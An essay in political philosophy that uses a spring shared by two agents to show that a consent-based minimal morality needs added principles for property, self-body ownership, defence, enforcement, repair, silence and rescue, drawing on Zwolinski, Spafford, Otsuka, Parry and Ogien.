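The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares "Clippy", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips, with a group of humans who also love paperclips but keep the law and fill only their own garages with them. He thinks that liberals should leave these people alone, as they would stamp collectors, and that peaceful AI systems with strange values may deserve similar tolerance. He doesn't claim that this tolerance is neutral, since it opposes anyone who wants to torture others in his own back yard and requires some account of when something becomes "someone's". He notes that its practical benefits often depend on the parties having broadly comparable power. Even perfect respect for boundaries might not be enough for a good future. If the paperclip lovers became rich by honest means, they could turn most of the universe into paperclips without wronging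 anyone, which Carlsmith thinks would be a catastrophic waste.

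## What has to be added to the rule

Two agents, A and B, live beside a spring that gives ten litres of water a day. Either could use all ten, so every litre one takes leaves a litre less for the other.

If a consent rule covers anything that leaves another agent worse off, A needs B's consent to drink from the spring, and B needs A's. If both refuse, both die of thirst. If the rule covers only boundary crossings, either agent may empty the spring while the other sleeps, because the water is neither part of the other's body nor the other's property.

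They could agree to take five litres each. But what they agree on will depend on what happens if they don't agree:

| Starting point | What happens without an agreement | Who can hold out for more |
|---|---|---|
| Neither may drink without the other's consent | Both go thirsty | Whoever can last longer without water |
| Both may drink freely | The faster one empties the spring | Whoever has the bigger bucket |
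| A owns the spring | A drinks and B goes thirsty | A |
| Each owns five litres a day | Each drinks five | Neither |

In the first row, an agent who can go a week without water can refuse to accept less than nine litres when bargaining with one who can last only two days. Whether the second agent's consent is voluntary depends on how much water he was entitled to before they started talking. The same is true of your consent when a thief offers to sell you back your medicine. The rule therefore needs a first division of the spring that doesn't come from consent, which the agents can then change by agreement.

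### Bodies and things

Zwolinski (2013), in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, makes a similar point with an example. A man is walking across an empty field when another jumps out of the bushes and clubs him on the head. If the attacker owns the field and the walker had no permission to be there, libertarians have to say that the walker aggressed first, even though the attacker looks like the aggressor. Zwolinski concludes that "aggression" here means violating property rights, so the non-aggression principle can't be fundamental.

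Rothbard's single axiom, non-aggression, needs at least one more premise. A reply from the Mises Institute accepts that the non-aggression principle doesn't tell us what property rights people have, and adds that Rothbard understood aggression to include violations of those rights. *The natural rights of children* describes his philosophy as having two basic premises, non-aggression and private property based on homesteading, which means acquiring unowned things by working on them.

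A single principle of non-interference might supply both, but only in some cases. If A already waters her garden from the spring, B interferes with her by diverting the stream, so perhaps she has a claim that he leave it alone. The principle works fairly well against latecomers, but it doesn't help if A and B arrive on the same morning, or if A fences off water that she isn't using yet.

The rule also has to settle who owns each body, since someone's consent to a tattoo counts only if the arm is already hers. Most libertarians hold that people own their bodies from the start. The philosopher Jesse Spafford argues in *Social Anarchism* (2023) that people have to acquire their bodies by an act of appropriation, as they would any unowned thing. He finds it arbitrary to require such an act for land but not for bodies. He also thinks his view makes it easier to explain why all self-owners have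 the same rights, because a person either has performed the act or hasn't. If people owned themselves because of their mental capacities, which come in degrees, one would expect cleverer people to have more rights.

Spafford admits that he still has to explain why adults have the power to appropriate but cats and very young children don't. This is awkward for a consent rule, because if a baby doesn't own her body yet, some other principle has to forbid sticking pins into her. Giving everyone a claim over their own body from the start is simpler, but it leaves Spafford's question about equality unanswered.

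### Taking what nobody owns

Suppose A reaches a spring first and fences it. Until then, B could drink there without wronging anyone. Now B supposedly has a duty to stay out, although he never agreed to the fence. In Hohfeld's terms, A has used a power to take away B's privilege.

A could avoid this objection by getting everyone's consent before she builds the fence. But almost all defenders of private property think this condition is too strict, because nobody could satisfy it, so nobody could own anything. Locke remarked that if people had needed such consent, they would have starved despite the plenty around them.

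Right-libertarians therefore let people appropriate things without asking. Many add a condition based on Locke's remark that the appropriator must leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick took this to mean, roughly, that nobody may end up worse off than if all land had stayed open to everyone. The argument for his version is that B has no complaint if the fence leaves him no worse off. Rothbard and some others add no such condition.

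Suppose that without fences A and B would each carry home five litres a day. A fences the spring, has it dug deeper so that it gives twenty litres, pays B six of them for his work and keeps fourteen. B is better off than he would be without the fence, so Nozick's condition allows it. Following the philosopher G. A. Cohen, Otsuka (2006) objects in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* that this lets a "first grabber" monopolise the opportunities. If B had woken up earlier, he would have had the fourteen litres and A the six.

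Otsuka allows people to appropriate unowned resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. He counts shares as equally advantageous if they let everyone reach the same level of welfare. If B has a kidney disease and needs seven litres to live as well as A does on three, B may take seven.

Otsuka argues that this is compatible with strong rights over one's own body. He imagines a woman whose only income is clothing that she weaves from her own hair. If the state takes half of the clothing, it takes part of what was her body. A farmer differs because she also uses land. If she could acquire the land only on condition that she share the harvest, the state takes nothing that was hers when it collects that share.

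He also describes an island where disabled people own the beaches and able-bodied people own the farmland. The farmers trade food for access to the beaches, so the disabled people can live well without anyone being forced to work for them. But this arrangement fails if the farmers want only enough to eat. Otsuka suggests that one could then tax only able-bodied people whom a court has properly convicted of crimes.

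His principle requires a way to compare the welfare of different agents, which may be impossible if one cares most about prayer and another about paperclips. He mentions a weaker principle, which Hillel Steiner once held, under which shares are equal if nobody would swap theirs for anyone else's. Each agent can judge this by its own standards, so the principle requires less agreement about what is good. But under it B gets only five litres, however badly his kidneys work.

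Spafford's objection to the fence is more general. Spafford (2023), in *The Moral Tyranny Constraint*, a chapter of the same book, starts from a common libertarian complaint that some people can impose costs on others at will. He turns it into a test for moral theories. In paraphrase:

> A theory of duties is acceptable only if, when everyone obeys it, nobody can unilaterally, foreseeably and by a free choice make others worse off than if she had chosen differently.

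A harm isn't unilateral if the other person consents to it or can still avoid it. A choice also isn't free in the relevant sense if justice requires it. For example, if a patient refuses an operation, the doctor who leaves him ill is only doing her duty.

The test concerns what would happen if everyone complied. If B respected A's fence, he would have no water, and A could have chosen not to build it. So a theory that simply lets her claim the spring fails the test, even if B would actually ignore the fence and drink as much as before.

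Spafford lets A appropriate something only if compliance with her claims would leave nobody worse off than if she had never existed. He adds that later waivers of those claims must not leave anyone worse off either. Without A, B would have all ten litres, so A seems unable to claim even one. For the same reason, B can't claim any. Spafford argues that this condition rules out all private property in external things and supports an egalitarian distribution.

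| View | May A fence the spring without asking B? |
|---|---|
| Rothbard | Yes, if she gets there first and works on it |
| Nozick | Yes, if B is no worse off than he would be without private property |
| Otsuka | Only the part that leaves B an equally advantageous share |
| Spafford | No, if respecting the fence costs B water he would have had without her |

One could object that Spafford's test, like a rule against lowering anyone's welfare, seems to forbid opening a rival bakery. Spafford discusses a similar case in which someone marries one suitor instead of another. He replies that nobody has to marry the disappointed suitor, but that other rights must make up for the loss. By the same reasoning, a baker could open her shop only if her rival got something in return, which is much more than a rule against boundary crossings requires.

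Each of the four views adds at least one principle to the rule and gives B duties that he may reject, so its authority doesn't come from his consent. Otsuka's and Nozick's views also need some account of what makes an agent better or worse off, and Spafford's test needs at least a common measure of advantage.

### Defending oneself and others

An attacker loses his claim against defensive force without consenting to anything, so the rule needs a separate permission for defence. The permission also needs a limit. If B sneaks up to A's half of the spring to take a cup of water and she can stop him only by shooting him, then shooting him is necessary to protect her property, but most people would say that she may not do it. Setting this limit requires comparing a cup of water with a life, which is easy for human beings but may not be for agents who can restore themselves from a copy.

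Defending other people raises a further problem, because the person under attack may refuse help. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, describes an attacker sawing through a lift's cable because he hates the man inside. A passer-by could save the man by shooting the attacker, but the man is a committed pacifist and refuses to let her. Many people think she must respect his refusal, since the life at stake is his.

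A consent rule doesn't explain this well. The bullet would enter the body of the attacker, who has lost his claim against it. The passer-by wouldn't touch the pacifist or his property, and she would leave him better off, so she doesn't need his permission under either the boundary trigger or the harm trigger.

Parry explains it with a further power. He argues that people can stop others from using their good as a justification, much as they can stop others from using their bodies or property. Once the pacifist has refused, the passer-by can no longer justify what she does by pointing out that it saves him. (She might still have another reason to shoot, for instance if the attacker were about to start on the next lift.)

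If rescuers needed actual consent, nobody could defend a sleeping person. Parry therefore requires only that the victim has not validly refused. The rule could exclude immoral or silly refusals, but then rescuers would need a view about which reasons are good enough.

This power can let one person block the rescue of a whole group. Suppose a rescuer can save five people by stopping a bomber, but will kill an innocent bystander as a side effect, and saving five lives is just enough to justify this. If one of the five validly refuses, the rescuer may count only four lives, which is too few to make the rescue permissible, even if the other four beg for it. Parry rejects the objection that the person who refuses owes it to the others to consent.

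His refusal is hard on the four, who can do nothing about it. But a rescuer who ignored it would be killing a bystander partly for the sake of someone who had asked her not to. If a rescue harms only the attacker, one victim's consent to being rescued may well be enough.

### Enforcement and proof

A says that B agreed to lend her his bucket. B says he didn't, and nobody else was there. The rule permits A to use the bucket only if B agreed, so someone has to decide whether he did.

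A judge chosen in advance would settle disputes between people who had accepted the same judge, but strangers often haven't, and a thief has good reason not to. A state could do the job instead, but Otsuka and Spafford both think that a state has authority only over people who have consented to it. Spafford derives this from his test. A legitimate state could order people to do burdensome things, and only a requirement of consent stops it from imposing such burdens at will. He adds that almost nobody has consented, so existing states cannot create duties for their citizens just by passing laws.

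Locke's appeal to tacit consent doesn't help much here. David Hume compared it to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on his ship, though somebody carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. Otsuka tries to make staying more voluntary. Anyone who didn't want to join a state could acquire land outside it and be the only lawmaker and enforcer there. If no suitable land were left, people could secede. Otsuka admits that this only weakens Hume's objection.

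Even if A and B each rule their own land, they can honestly reach different verdicts on who lent whom a bucket. B may then go to A's house to fetch what he believes is his, while she believes he is attacking her.

Even a judge everyone accepts will make mistakes. If a court convicts people when it is 95% sure of their guilt, about five in every hundred of them will be innocent. The court will have used force against people who attacked nobody and may never have agreed to a trial. Enforcement therefore needs permission to use force based on evidence of guilt, which is broader than permission to stop actual attackers.

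The judge also has to know who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. If A must prove that B consented, honest borrowers will sometimes have to pay, and if B must prove that he refused, some thieves will keep what they took. For serious acts on someone's body, wrongly ruling against A seems much less bad than wrongly ruling against B, but assigning the burden of proof still requires comparing the two mistakes. Enforcing the rule also requires courts, which need money and witnesses.

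### Repair after a breach

If A breaks B's bucket without permission, she has violated the rule, but she still needs to know what she owes him. Spafford argues that a theory giving assault victims no claim to redress would fail his test, because attackers could then make others worse off at will.

B can settle the matter by accepting a new bucket. But if A could make amends only on terms that B accepted, B might demand her whole share of the spring, which is more than her wrong to him justifies. They therefore need an outside measure of B's loss, which brings back the difficulty of replacing consent with compensation. A nap in an empty house causes no loss, so the trespasser may owe only an apology.

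Zwolinski raises a related problem about fraud. Suppose a man sells you a fake Renoir as a genuine one. Libertarians usually say you may use force to get your money back. But if aggression means physical violence, the seller hasn't committed any, and the police who use force to recover the money are the aggressors.

George H. Smith, in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, answers with Rothbard's theory of contracts. If you pay a jeweller $1,000 for a diamond ring and he has no ring to give you, the title to the money returns to you. His refusal to pay it back keeps you from using your own property. This is a good answer, but it depends on a theory of how titles move from one person to another. And if the jeweller has already spent the money, it isn't clear which of your possessions he is keeping, so a duty to repay you from his other property needs a further reason.

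A consent rule can deal with the fraud itself more directly, because a lie about what the buyer is getting can invalidate his consent. But it still needs a rule for remedying the fraud afterwards.

### A default for silence

If A calls across the valley to ask whether she may borrow B's bucket and he doesn't answer, the consent rule treats his silence as a no, because only a yes makes borrowing permissible. That seems right for borrowing, but if a wolf were attacking B, A could help him without waiting for an answer. A shared convention can give silence another meaning, but not for a newcomer who has never agreed to it. To count his silence about the convention as agreement, one would already have to know what his silence meant.

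A can't simply choose the default either. Suppose she puts up a notice at the spring saying that anyone who doesn't object by noon agrees to let her take nine litres. Few people would think B loses his water by ignoring it. Spafford's test doesn't clearly explain why, since B could have avoided the loss by objecting. A better explanation is that the notice gives B a chore he never accepted. If notices like this were valid, his neighbours could make him spend every morning reading them.

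The right default may also depend on what kind of agent has failed to reply. If one agent takes ten years to answer a question and another lives for only five, the second will never hear the answer. Treating silence as a no protects the slow agent but may stop the fast one from using anything they share. A default adds little to the rule itself, but agents need to know something about each other to apply it.

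### Emergencies and rescue

Proxies can sometimes decide for people who can't decide for themselves, but in some emergencies the person says no. Zwolinski, borrowing from Hume, imagines that he could save the world from destruction by lightly scratching your finger. If you refuse and the rule has no exceptions, he must let the world perish. He also asks whether it would really be wrong to impose a very small tax on billionaires to vaccinate tens of thousands of poor children.

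An exception for such cases can't come from consent, because it matters only when someone refuses. It also requires agents to decide how much good justifies a crossing of a given size. In a later paper, *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, Zwolinski (2016) defends a more moderate version of the principle but thinks a full defence of libertarianism can't rely on non-aggression alone.

Another of his objections concerns a father who lets his three-year-old son starve. Rothbard held that parents have no enforceable duty to keep their children alive. On that view, the father violates nobody's rights as long as he doesn't forcibly stop the boy from finding food, but a neighbour who climbs over the fence to bring the boy bread is trespassing.

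Smith defends the non-aggression principle but rejects Rothbard's view of parents. One could say that the father took on a duty to feed the boy by keeping him, as a babysitter does by accepting a job. The boy then has a claim to food, and the neighbour is enforcing it. On this argument the duty comes from an earlier choice, but the argument doesn't apply to strangers.

A general duty to rescue makes the rule more demanding, and it has to bind people who never accepted it. Strangers could promise to rescue each other, but a strong swimmer who never goes near deep water has little reason to join such an agreement, and someone who is already drowning may not have joined in time.

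Such a duty needs limits too. Spafford imagines a hiker who falls into an abandoned well hidden by moss and leaves. He sees nothing obviously wrong with requiring a bystander to take on a moderate burden to rescue the hiker. But he thinks it would be clearly wrong to require this for a caver who climbed down knowing the risks, since people could then impose the burden of a rescue on others whenever they liked. Many people would still think the bystander ought to lower the caver a rope if he had one.

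It can also be unclear who has the duty. In another of Spafford's cases, two people see a child drowning in a pond. One could save her without sacrificing anything but refuses, so it seems that the other must save her at a modest sacrifice. Spafford presents this as an objection to his own test, because the first person's refusal has left the second worse off. Perhaps the rescuer could claim the price of his clothes from the person who refused, but the rescue shouldn't wait until they have settled that.

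### Ogien's three principles

Ruwen Ogien tried to work out how few principles a morality could have. *Le cimeterre d'Ogien* (Tavaglione, 2006) lists the three that Ogien defended in a 2004 book: be neutral between ideas of the good life, give equal value to everyone's interests, and intervene only when someone does a flagrant wrong to others. Ramond's *Minimal à fond* summarises the later version, which starts from not harming others and replaces neutrality with indifference to what people do to themselves.

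According to Foray's *Éducation à l'autonomie et minimalisme moral* (2021), Ogien asked in 2007 whether the principle against harm was enough on its own, and decided to keep equal consideration as well. The spring example suggests why he might need it. If A gives her spare water to everyone except members of one religion, she might not be harming the people she leaves out, but she isn't treating them as equals.

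Dropping a principle doesn't always narrow a morality's scope. ethique.xyz's *Questions about Ruwen Ogien's Minimal Ethics & this website* points out that a theory with only the harm principle would have fewer principles than Ogien's, but would cover more of life if it also applied that principle to what people do to themselves.

Ogien had an unusual reason for staying neutral about the good life. He noticed that people may not agree about justice any more than about how to live, since some want to reward merit while others want to meet needs. At the spring, A might claim the water because she dug the channel, and B because he is thirstier. Liberals often argue instead that people can agree about justice even though they will never agree about how to live.

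So he argued that ideas of the good life have no moral value of their own. A high-ranking Nazi may have led a coherent, carefully planned life, and a pirate an adventurous one. Each life is good by some standard, but neither is moral, because both men treated others unjustly. Tavaglione finds weaknesses in the form of this argument and thinks the older liberal strategy is more economical. The examples show that living well isn't enough to make someone moral, but they don't show that it contributes nothing.

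*La morale et ses limites* (Jouan, 2018) reviews a collection of essays on Ogien in which several philosophers defend duties to oneself. For example, Charles Larmore appeals to each person's responsibility for his own existence, and Peter Railton argues that consent has only limited moral force. Other critics say Ogien confused morality with politics. A person can think she owes it to herself not to waste her talents without wanting the state to punish her if she does. Ogien hoped that people who gave up moral paternalism would also become less willing to support paternalistic laws.

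Jouan thinks Ogien had some reason to worry about the law. In 1995, France's highest administrative court allowed a ban on dwarf-tossing on the ground that it violated human dignity, even though the man customers threw had agreed to it and wanted to keep his job. Ogien's indifference to what people do to themselves doesn't settle this case by itself, because the customers are doing something to another person. One also has to add that the man's consent makes any harm to him just.

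Other critics think Ogien's principles protect people too little. Corinne Pelluchon and Marie Gaille raise this worry about procreation and the family. Foray raises it about schools, because teachers who merely avoid harming their pupils teach them nothing. Ogien accepted public education as a matter of political justice, and held that it should not impose an idea of the good life, but his moral theory contains no duty to help. According to ethique.xyz, even giving money to the poor falls outside morality on his view, so it isn't "morally good".

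Ogien nevertheless wanted a society with far more economic equality and far freer customs. Patrick Savidan doubts that a purely negative idea of freedom can support both aims, and suggests that Ogien borrow from Rawls's theory of justice. Ogien disliked the way Rawls justified some inequalities, because he thought it gave them a moral meaning they don't have. But Ogien's own three principles don't determine how much water A and B should each get. His principle against harm already includes one of the additions, a permission to intervene when someone tries to harm another, but the division of the spring has to come from his political views.

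### What each addition costs

The number of principles in a theory depends partly on how it is written down. In the blog post *Can We Find a Prime Directive?*, Cook looks for one commandment that could replace all others. His longer version is a single sentence, but it contains five conditions for valid consent and five verbs for what people must not do to another's person, property or liberty. He chose the word "liberty" partly because he thinks it implies a right to use protective force. In the table, an addition increases the number of principles if it answers a question that the bare consent rule leaves open, even if it could fit into the same sentence.

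| Addition | Could consent supply it? | Which kind of minimality it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls each body | No, because consent about a body counts only if it comes from whoever already controls it | Number |
| Who owns which things | Only by changing an earlier allocation | Number, usually content, and demand if owners have to share |
| Defending oneself | No, because the attacker doesn't agree | Number, and some content to judge how much force is too much |
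| Defending others | The victim can accept or refuse help, but the attacker doesn't agree | Number, and content if some refusals don't count |
| Enforcement and proof | Only among people who have accepted the same judge | Number, content in weighing mistakes, and demand in paying for courts |
| Repair after a breach | Yes, if both sides accept a settlement | Number, content in measuring losses, and demand on the wrongdoer |
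| A default for silence | Only among people who already share a convention | Number, and a little content |
| An exception for emergencies | No, if the person refuses or cannot answer and left no instructions | Number and content |
| A duty to rescue | Only for people who have taken it on | Number, demand, and some content in setting its limits |
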